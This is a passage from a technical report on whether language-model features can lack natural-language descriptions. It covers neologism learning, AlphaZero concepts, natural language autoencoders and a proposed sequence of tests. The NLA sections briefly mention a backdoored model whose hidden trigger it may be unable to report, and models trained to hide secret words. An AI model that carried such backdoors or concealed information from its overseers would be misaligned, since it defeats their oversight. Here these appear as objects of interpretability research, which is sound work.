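4. **People can learn the pattern from examples but can't state it.** Native speakers of English say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few could give the rule.

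The first three claims are about length, each stronger than the one before, while the claim about learning from examples is about what people can do. The rule about the ball can be stated in three words, "size before colour", so a pattern can have a short description even if most people who follow it couldn't give one. The list of surnames is the reverse case, since nobody could work out from a few examples which other surnames belong on it.

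A feature that people have no words for must be learnable from examples but impossible to describe at reasonable length. The MoCo photograph groups came closest to meeting both conditions, but better wording might have described them. Most other reported cases show only that no single word or short phrase names the concept.

### Teaching a model new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that researchers need new words to understand AI. They assume that people and machines form different concepts, and they worry that familiar labels hide the difference. For example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the neuron matches what people mean by sentiment, whereas an invented word would remind researchers that it probably doesn't.

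However, Hewitt and colleagues accept that "it may be possible to derive a natural language description for any concept", even if that description is long and cumbersome. Their argument is about the drawbacks of not having a word for a concept, so it doesn't depend on any concept being impossible to describe.

They also show how to teach a model a new word. They add a token $w$ to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding $E_w$, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training data are prompts $x$ that contain the new word, each with a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$:

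$$\min_{E_w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y_c,y_r)\big]$$

The loss $L$ is small when the model favours the preferred response, so the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the two kinds of response.

Two of the three words taught Google's Gemma something people can already name. One made it write longer answers when asked. The other made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and even with 100 guesses it would have found a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. The word raised that chance substantially.

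The third word was meant to capture Gemma's own idea of a good response. Gemma scored its own answers, and the training pairs contrasted its highest-scoring answers with its lowest-scoring ones. When prompts asked for "extremely good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", the answers averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma answered effusively under the "good" prompt and refused under the "not good" one. If that example is typical, a short phrase would describe much of what Gemma prefers.

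In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked models about the new words, with questions such as what kind of responses a word refers to, and had Gemini summarise the answers. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the summary correctly gave the meaning as answering incorrectly. Some questions did not get useful replies.

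*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about both papers, gives a stranger example. The researchers had trained a word on very terse, single-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms, a small Gemma model suggested "lack". This looked like a mistake, but when they requested a tiramisu recipe and asked for "a lack answer", they got "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same clipped tone. The post calls such words "machine-only synonyms".

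The clipped style is easy to describe, so "lack" isn't evidence of a concept that people have no words for. It does show that a word can guide a model's output while telling people nothing useful. Language models score automatic labels, so a label could in principle score well in the same way.

When the researchers wanted answers that were at once short, numerical and likely, training a new word for each property worked better than showing the model a few examples in the prompt. But the researchers had chosen these properties because they could already name them. The blog post also acknowledges that nobody knows when models can describe what they have learned, and raises the question of whether models do worse on patterns less tied to particular words, which are the patterns most likely to lack a description.

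### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games, so it is a more promising place to look for unfamiliar concepts than a model trained on human writing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

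Like an SAE feature, each concept was a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that its search had considered and rejected. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations $t$ moves into the chosen and rejected lines, they looked for

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every } t$$

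Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, keeps most of its entries at zero. The condition as written also allows $v=0$, so their code presumably requires a positive margin. To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, they used only positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

Schut and colleagues then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions typical of the concept and tested whether it then chose the final version's moves in new positions. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games served as a control. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
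- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations on human games, and again from those on its own games. They kept a concept only if its own games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. As further evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something new, Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions in its activations at the layer they used, for 17,184 positions from its own games and 17,184 from human games. They found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the two sets of positions were about equally varied. The count doesn't show that any of the extra directions is a useful concept, so the teaching study matters more.

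Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages and numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
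| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. If the puzzles were independent, chance would produce a difference this large only a few percent of the time. But the grandmasters had no control like the random positions used for the networks, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the second test.

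The study also doesn't show that the concepts lack words. Schut and colleagues say that communicating such concepts may require new language, and that they avoided the problem by teaching from examples. They didn't test whether a written description would have worked as well. Their novelty filter measures how well human games represent a concept, which has little to do with how hard the concept is to describe.

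Schut and colleagues do describe the two concepts they discuss in most detail. One involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, combined with tactical threats. The grandmaster who studied it solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterwards, and could explain in words that one of AlphaZero's bishop moves was clever because it provoked a pawn move that created a weakness. The other involves playing for space despite having less material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying this concept but missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards, and they conclude that the concept probably wasn't learned.

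These descriptions of AlphaZero's concepts may name only the general theme. A player who read "play for space despite having less material" might still not know when to do it without a much longer description or many examples. The study therefore makes it plausible that some of AlphaZero's concepts can't be adequately described in a short phrase, but it can't show that a longer explanation would fail.

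### Reasons to doubt that such concepts are common

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. The writers should therefore be able to name much of what helps a model predict this text, such as its topic, tone or grammar.

One reply is that people also leave patterns in their writing without noticing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied three things that a text can reveal unintentionally: a blogger's age, a book's period and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify these either from the text or from English descriptions that another model had written using only Qwen's activations. Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions, for almost all 32 ways of asking.

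So a model can contain information that is missing from its answers to questions about it. But the reader received this information in English, and "the writer's native language" is a short, familiar phrase. The cues that reveal that language could still be much harder to describe than the conclusion.

Hewitt and colleagues reply that machines will surpass people in more areas, as AlphaGo did in the board game Go, and that the gap between human and machine concepts will then widen. This prediction about future systems is a reason to keep looking for concepts that people have no words for, but it isn't evidence about the features that score badly now.

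Another objection is that words can describe any definable pattern, given enough space. This is literally true of every SAE feature, since someone could print the weights that determine when it is active, along with the model's own weights. But nobody could read the printout and predict which sentences activate the feature. A description has to be short enough for a reader to apply, so claims that people have no words for a concept need to set a limit on the description's length.

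A vocabulary of 10,000 words can form 100 million two-word names, so each of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet could have its own. But an arbitrary name would only identify the feature, as its number already does, and would not tell a reader what activates it.

The intruder tests are also evidence against models holding concepts alien to people, because Paulo and Belrose found the intruder more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. However, the features came from one very small model, and features that neither they nor Claude could recognise may still represent such concepts. Paulo and Belrose could also have recognised patterns that they couldn't put into words.

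### Writing out a whole activation in English

A more direct approach is to translate a model's activations into English and test how much of each activation can be recovered from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, does this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. The verbaliser describes an activation $h$ in English, and the reconstructor uses only this text to produce an estimate $\hat h$ of the activation. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$.

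The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $\bar h$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 1 is perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average gives 0.

An NLA avoids some of the problems with short labels. It describes everything in an activation at once instead of one dictionary feature at a time. Its text can run to almost 500 tokens, so it could describe a concept that takes a paragraph to explain.

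Both models start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries written by Claude, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training on reconstruction raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The NLA's text also has some connection to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the text suggested that Claude planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, reconstructed activations from both versions of the text and added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with a rhyme that fitted the edit.

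### Does the unexplained variance measure what English can't carry?

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Several things other than the limits of English could explain this remainder, so it can't be taken as the share of the model's activations that English can't express.

Some of the shortfall comes from limited training rather than from the limits of English. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half.

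The length limit matters too. Suppose that activations followed a normal distribution and varied equally and independently in $d$ dimensions. By a standard result in information theory, the most that a text carrying $B$ bits could explain is

$$\text{FVE}_{\max}=1-2^{-2B/d}$$

Readable English is quite predictable, so suppose each token carries only three bits. A 500-token text then carries 1,500 bits, which could explain at most 41% of the variance in activations with 4,000 dimensions if they varied equally in every direction. NLAs can do better because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. But the same limit would apply to any 1,500-bit code, whether or not it was in English.

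If the text didn't have to be readable, each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000 could carry 17 bits, and the limit would be 95%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something like this in some early runs without the training on summaries, where the text turned into gibberish while the FVE went up. But gibberish might just specify an activation more precisely, so the higher FVE wouldn't show that the readable text had left out a concept.

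A text can also be informative without improving the reconstruction, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show with a simple example. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right cancel out, so the average of the remaining possibilities is still zero. For activations and reconstructions of length 1, the lowest expected error after reading a text $z$ is

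$$2-2\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]\rVert$$

This equals 2 with or without the text. The verbaliser would get no reward for "horizontal", although that one word is accurate.

Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why a text might not mention useful information: it may not be in the activation, the training may not reward mentioning it, or the NLA may not have learned to report it yet. They trained their NLAs for 500 rounds. After about 100, the texts became less informative about a book's period and the methods Qwen used to solve maths problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. But the texts kept getting better at revealing secret words that other versions of Qwen had learned to hide. So what a text leaves out depends partly on when training stops.

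Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a backdoor, which behaves differently when its input contains a hidden trigger. The model might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. But the trigger could be a single ordinary word, so a model may be unable to report something about itself that English can easily express.

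A high FVE wouldn't rule out wordless concepts either, because the score is an average over all the variance. A concept could account for only 0.1% of the variance and still affect what the model writes, and an NLA with an FVE of 0.99 could miss it completely.

### Texts that identify an activation without describing it

Even when a natural language autoencoder (NLA) reconstructs an activation well, its text may not describe what the activation represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. The two phrases would score equally if the reconstructor recovered only Texas from them, but only the first shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

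The text can even be false. Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, using a language model to compare each claim in the text with the passage that produced the activation. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the passage. Some may still describe the activation accurately, since a model can represent things the passage doesn't mention, such as its prediction of what comes next. The texts were also informative enough that another model, given only the text, could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

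When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, an index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose along with the FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The two teams used different models and judges, but better reconstruction did not make the texts more accurate in either case.

The starting point of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) seems to matter more for the accuracy of its text than for reconstruction. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes NLAs that began with deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. According to Lek and colleagues, a study by Zhang and Turner found that different starting points led to similar reconstruction accuracy even though the texts differed in plausibility.

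Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it accurately, using one released NLA. The test used the NLA's reconstructor to determine which of two texts better matched an activation. The NLA's own text matched better than texts about other activations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which could easily be chance given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points.

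The test treats the NLA's original text as true, although these texts contain many false claims. The judge may often have been comparing a partly wrong text with a slightly more wrong one. The 60.2% figure is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of how well the reconstructor detects falsehoods, but it still shows that changing a claim often has little effect on the match.

Evidence suggests that a private code between the two models does not explain why inaccurate text can still produce good reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. In Denamganaï's test, a paraphrase by an unrelated model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from another activation's text.

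However, a text can identify something by giving near misses, which would still work after translation. One passage in Lek and colleagues' study gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text offered "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", among other names. None is right, but together they suggest something about the real name's spelling. An NLA might similarly convey a concept that has no words by listing things that resemble it. The reconstruction could then be very good even though the text only gave examples and never described the concept.

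## Which tests, in which order, would tell the cases apart?

No single test described so far can identify a feature that words cannot describe. A feature that recurs across dictionaries may have a bad label, and one that people recognise from examples may have a good description that nobody has written yet. But each test makes some explanations of a low score less likely, so researchers can combine the tests. The sequence below is this report's synthesis, not an established standard, and nobody seems to have run all of it on a language model.

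The closest precedent is the protein study by Jedryszek and Crook. They checked whether each feature recurred in two other dictionaries, ran an intruder test, had a language model describe the feature, and compared the descriptions with annotations of known proteins.

### The sequence

The steps run roughly from the cheapest per feature to the most expensive:

1. Score the feature again on several fresh draws of passages. Features whose average score rises to the normal range had only been unlucky.
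2. Check whether the feature recurs in other dictionaries, and whether amplifying or removing it has a more specific effect than doing the same to random directions. Features that fail both checks are more likely to be noise.
3. Use an intruder test to see whether people or a language model can recognise the feature from examples.
4. Write new labels under a growing length limit, and score them on passages that the explainer hasn't seen. If the score rises, the feature was mislabelled.
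5. If no label works, test whether a learner can predict the feature's activations on new passages after seeing a set of examples or learning a new word for the feature.

Step 2 needs extra dictionaries, which are expensive to train but cost little per feature after that. Jedryszek and Crook paid US$28.76 for intruder tests on 141 features, and they think two more training runs would have cost more. At their price per item, 50 items for each of 1,000 features would cost about $255. A researcher with a small batch and only one dictionary should therefore run the intruder test first.

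Low recurrence is also a poor reason to discard a feature. Four features for zinc-binding sites and one for a catalytic histidine fell below Jedryszek and Crook's recurrence cut-off, although protein data supported the descriptions of all five. The cut-off kept only 9 of the 17 features that passed their intruder test. It is safer to use recurrence to decide which features to examine first.

In step 4, the score has to penalise labels that are too broad. Ten of Jedryszek and Crook's features were active on a small fraction of one amino acid's occurrences. For these features, they calculated that a rule predicting activity on every occurrence would have a median correlation of 0.08 on random stretches of protein but 0.47 on a mixture of top-activating and random stretches, like the one OpenAI used. Discrimination scoring against similar features would help expose such broad labels.

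Jedryszek and Crook also checked the two parts of each description separately. All 17 claims about which amino acids activate a feature held up, but only 11 of 16 testable claims about the context did. For the catalytic histidine feature, they used other histidines as the baseline instead of all amino acids. This reduced the apparent enrichment from 4,516-fold to 114-fold, which is still strong evidence for the description.

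Step 5 differs from the intruder test because the learner gets many examples, from weak activations to strong ones, and has to make predictions about ordinary passages. An experiment by Chen shows why this step needs a control. Chen trained a small network to predict activations from labels and passages, then trained the same network without labels. The second version still reached 83% of the first one's score on new features. The passages came from Neuronpedia, so the position of the peak alone could have helped a great deal. Researchers should compare a learner that gets the feature's own examples with one that gets another feature's examples.

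A claim that people can learn a feature from examples has to be tested on people. The model that contains the feature already computes it, so it might learn a new word for the feature even if the pattern meant nothing to people.

### What each explanation predicts

This table gives the results one would expect for different kinds of low-scoring feature:

| Kind of feature | Fresh draws | Recurrence or effect | Intruder test | Longer labels | Learner with examples |
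|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with an unlucky score | Score rises | Usually | Usually passes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Artefact of training | Stays low | Usually neither | Usually fails | Little gain | Usually fails |
| Needs a long description | Stays low | Usually | Usually passes | Score rises | Succeeds |
| Several unrelated triggers | Low or variable | Often | Middling accuracy | Score rises with each trigger | Succeeds if the examples cover every trigger |
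| Best described by its output | Stays low | Specific effect | Often fails | Rises only on a test of effects | Often fails |
| Without words | Stays low | Usually | Usually passes | Stays low | Succeeds |

Some combinations of results remain ambiguous:

| Result | Possible explanations | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable, but doesn't recur | A rare real feature, or a direction that happens to group similar passages | More dictionaries, and the same test on random directions |
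| Recurs, but nobody recognises it and no label works | An output feature, a pattern that needs longer passages, or one that the judge can't see | Labels for effects, longer passages, other judges |
| Recognisable, but no label works | A feature without words, or a poor explainer or scorer | Other writers and scorers, people as well as models |

The last of these is the hardest to resolve, because success in step 5 confirms only that the pattern is learnable, and a mislabelled feature is learnable too.

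### How many intruders must a judge find?

If a judge guesses in an intruder test, with a 20% chance of being right on each item, the chance of getting at least $k$ of $n$ items right is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,0.2^{\,j}\,0.8^{\,n-j}$$

Paulo and Belrose usually judged 10 to 20 items per feature themselves and gave Claude 50. On 10 items, a judge who guesses has a 12% chance of getting at least 4 right and a 3.3% chance of getting at least 5, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 5 correct answers. On 50 items, the chance is 6.1% for at least 15 and 3.1% for at least 16, so the test requires at least 16.

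| Items | Correct answers required | Pass by guessing | Pass if true accuracy is 40% | Pass if true accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 37% | 62% |
| 50 | 16 | 3.1% | 90% | over 99% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.1% | 55% | 94% |

Among 1,000 noise features, about 30 would pass either of the first two tests. Requiring 20 correct answers out of 50 would reduce this to about one, but would also reject nearly half of the features on which the judge's true accuracy is 40%. It is better to retest the features that pass, using 50 new items and the same threshold of 16. About one noise feature in 1,000 would pass both rounds, compared with 82% of the features with a true accuracy of 40%.

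All of this assumes that a judge who can't see the pattern is right 20% of the time, but the marks on the passages can make guessing much easier. In Jedryszek and Crook's data, the strongest activation is always in the middle of an active passage. If they had marked random positions in the intruder, a rule that picked the passage with an unmarked centre would have been right 80.4% of the time. Instead, they copied the mark positions from another of the feature's own passages, and a rule based on mark positions scored 20.4%.

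Chen proposes a similar remedy for fuzzing but hasn't tested it. Copying the positions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the number of marks could still differ. A rule that used this difference scored 24.2%, and a judge who guessed with that accuracy would pass the 16-of-50 test about 13% of the time instead of 3%.

Beating chance is also a weak criterion. In Jedryszek and Crook's study, 61 of 141 features did significantly better than chance, but only 17 reached the required 50% accuracy. A judge could reach 46% on a feature with four unrelated triggers by looking for unmatched passages, and that feature would then pass the 16-of-50 test 98% of the time. Researchers should report the accuracy as well as whether it beats chance.

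### Calibration with planted features

The binomial formula gives the error rate for pure guessing, but not how often a real feature of each kind would pass. Researchers could estimate that pass rate with planted features, which are artificial features that follow a known rule. A labelling pipeline needs only passages and a record of activations, so researchers can generate the record with a program and mix the planted features in with the real ones.

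At least four kinds would be useful:

- **A simple rule with a name.** The feature is active on the days of the week. It should pass every test, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the pipeline.
- **A four-part disjunction.** The feature is active on chess openings, Portuguese surnames, the word "although" and closing brackets. Short labels should score poorly, and longer ones should do better.
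- **A consistent rule with no common name.** The feature might be active when a weighted sum of sentence length, commas and words of Latin origin passes a threshold.
- **Random firing.** The feature is active on tokens picked at random. The share of these features that pass a test is its false-positive rate.

Planted features should be active about as often as the real ones and with a similar spread of strengths, because recall bias depends on how rare a feature is.

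The rule with no common name is the hardest to plant, because anyone who can program a rule can describe it. A feature built from a programmed rule can test how a pipeline handles patterns without a short name, but not patterns that can't be put into words. For a stricter test, several people could sort passages into two groups by example, without stating a rule, and the feature would be active on the passages they all put in the first group. Researchers would then have to check that nobody else can reproduce the groups from the sorters' written reasons.

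Random firing, by contrast, is too easy to reject. Real artefacts may be active on related passages, as some of the features Korznikov and colleagues obtained with random encoder directions seem to be. A calibration should include some features like these too.

Jedryszek and Crook's experience shows why planted features are useful. They added their 20 control features only because their pilot scores looked suspiciously flat. Without the controls, they say, a fault in their setup would have looked just like features that nobody could interpret. But the controls all had the simplest kind of rule. On six features for structural or functional contexts, the same judge averaged only 48%, about half its accuracy on the controls.

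The number of planted and random features also limits how precisely their pass rates can be estimated. If all 20 of 20 planted features pass, the true pass rate could still be as low as 86% (a one-sided 95% limit). If 3 of 100 random features pass, the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

A planted record of activations has no direction inside the model, so it can't be used to calibrate step 2. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) could help with that calibration because it generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Researchers could train several dictionaries on these activations and count how often each known feature recurs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check three SAE benchmarks, none of which scores written labels. The artificial activations don't come from text,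 so an explainer would have no passages to read.

### What labellers missed in FIND

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides a precedent for planted features, with more than 2,000 functions whose correct descriptions are known. The functions most like features take a word and return a number for how closely it relates to a concept. Of these, 140 have a single concept, such as "road transport", and 60 respond to either of two. Another 75 functions map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, and 50 of these have an exception. For instance, a function might return "undefined" for every country in South America.

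The best labeller, a GPT-4 agent that chose its own inputs to each function, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It scored 0.56 on the concept functions, partly because it tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which show nothing about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave the agent ten starting words, two of them related to the concept, its score rose to 0.89. An agent that searches for its own examples may therefore favour familiar concepts before it writes any label.

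The agents almost never found the exceptions, but their scores hardly reflected this. Schwettmann and colleagues had a language model read each description and pick the matching example out of three, ten times per function. Only two of the ten sets tested the exception, so a description that ignored it could still score at least 0.8. Functions with exceptions even scored slightly higher than those without. A label like "the word *stop*" likewise loses little by omitting a condition when few of the test passages depend on it.

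These results come from 2023, and current models would probably find more of the exceptions, but the test would still barely penalise missing them. FIND also has no concept function that fires at random or lacks a name, so it covers only the first kind of planted feature and a two-part version of the second.

### A hypothetical batch of 1,000 features

This example uses invented numbers to show how errors build up. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 features that scored low on a single draw: 600 ordinary features with unlucky scores, 240 noise features, 120 mislabelled features and 40 that existing words don't describe. Each percentage in the table is the share of that group that continues from the row above.

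| Stage | Ordinary | Noise | Mislabelled | Without words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low on one draw | 600 | 240 | 120 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Still low after fresh draws | 90 (15%) | 216 (90%) | 108 (90%) | 36 (90%) | 450 |
| Recurs or has a specific effect | 72 (80%) | 22 (10%) | 86 (80%) | 29 (80%) | 209 |
| Passes the intruder test | 68 (95%) | 1 (3%) | 65 (75%) | 23 (80%) | 157 |
| No longer label works | 3 (5%) | 1 (95%) | 13 (20%) | 22 (95%) | 39 |
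| Learner succeeds with examples | 3 (80%) | 0 (5%) | 10 (80%) | 18 (80%) | 31 |

The first step removes the most features, mainly ones that didn't belong in the batch. The second sets aside 241 features, of which 194 are noise. Deleting all 241 would wrongly remove the other 47, about one in five. Another 52 features fail the intruder test, but only 21 of those are noise. Many of the other 31 may be output features, so they should still get a label based on their effects.

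Of the 31 features left at the end, 18 can't be described in words. The other 13 have good descriptions that the explainer didn't find or the scorer couldn't apply. Those 13 would remain even if every feature in the batch could be described in words, so a researcher can't take the existence of a final group as evidence that some features can't be.

The last step hardly changes the proportions, because learners do as well on mislabelled features as on features without words. Better labelling would help more. If step 4 found a good label for 95% of the mislabelled features instead of 80%, the final group would shrink to about 23 features, still including the same 18 without words.

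The sequence also loses 22 of the 40 features without words. Rescoring removes 4, the recurrence check 7, the intruder test 6, the longer labels 1 and the final step 4. The final group would therefore undercount these features and also include some that don't belong.

The 3% pass rate for noise is optimistic because it assumes pure guessing. Suppose instead that the noise features that survive step 2 group related passages, so that 30% of them pass the intruder test and a learner can predict 80% of those left. About five noise features would then reach the end of the tests.

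Multiplying the rates also assumes that, within each group, passing one test doesn't affect the chance of passing the next. That is unlikely, because a feature with a subtle pattern may be hard for every judge. Running planted features through steps 3 to 5 together would show how closely the errors are related.

### Reporting the results

A label score should appear beside a score based on examples. They have different chance levels, so it helps to put both on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect performance is 1. If $s$ is the score and $c$ is the score from guessing, the adjusted score is

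$$s'=\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

When scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, a detection score of 0.58 becomes 0.16, and 34 correct answers out of 50 in an intruder test become 0.60. The two tasks still differ in difficulty, so a small gap means little, but a gap this large suggests that the label misses something visible in the examples.

Chen recommends reporting each label score alongside a baseline, the best score that any rule can get if it doesn't use the label. The label score counts as evidence about the label only if it is above the baseline and falls to the baseline or below when the label is shuffled.

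Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that includes the corpus, the passage sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. They suggest caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features on two draws overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Someone studying low-scoring features should also calculate the overlap for the bottom of the ranking. The checklist leaves out the scorer, the source of the negatives and the statistic, all of which can change a score considerably.

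Features that reach the end without a good label should go into a class called "unnamed", with their examples attached. An entry might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Class | Unnamed |
| Best label so far | Four parts, written by two explainers and one person |
| Detection score, 14 draws | 0.58 |
| Detection score with a shuffled label | 0.51 |
| Best rule that ignores the label | 0.52 |
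| Intruder test | 34 of 50, then 31 of 50 on new items |
| Recurrence | In 6 of 8 other dictionaries |
| Examples | 40 active passages from all strengths, 40 similar inactive ones |

"Unnamed" is a better term than "unnameable" because it means only that nobody has found a good label yet. When researchers have a stronger explainer, they can run it on these features first. Until then, the examples let people use the feature without a label, and the similar passages where the feature is inactive show its limits.

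Papers should also report the number of features removed at each step, including those set aside as probable noise. With those counts and the pass rates from planted features, a reader can estimate how far the named features misrepresent the whole dictionary.
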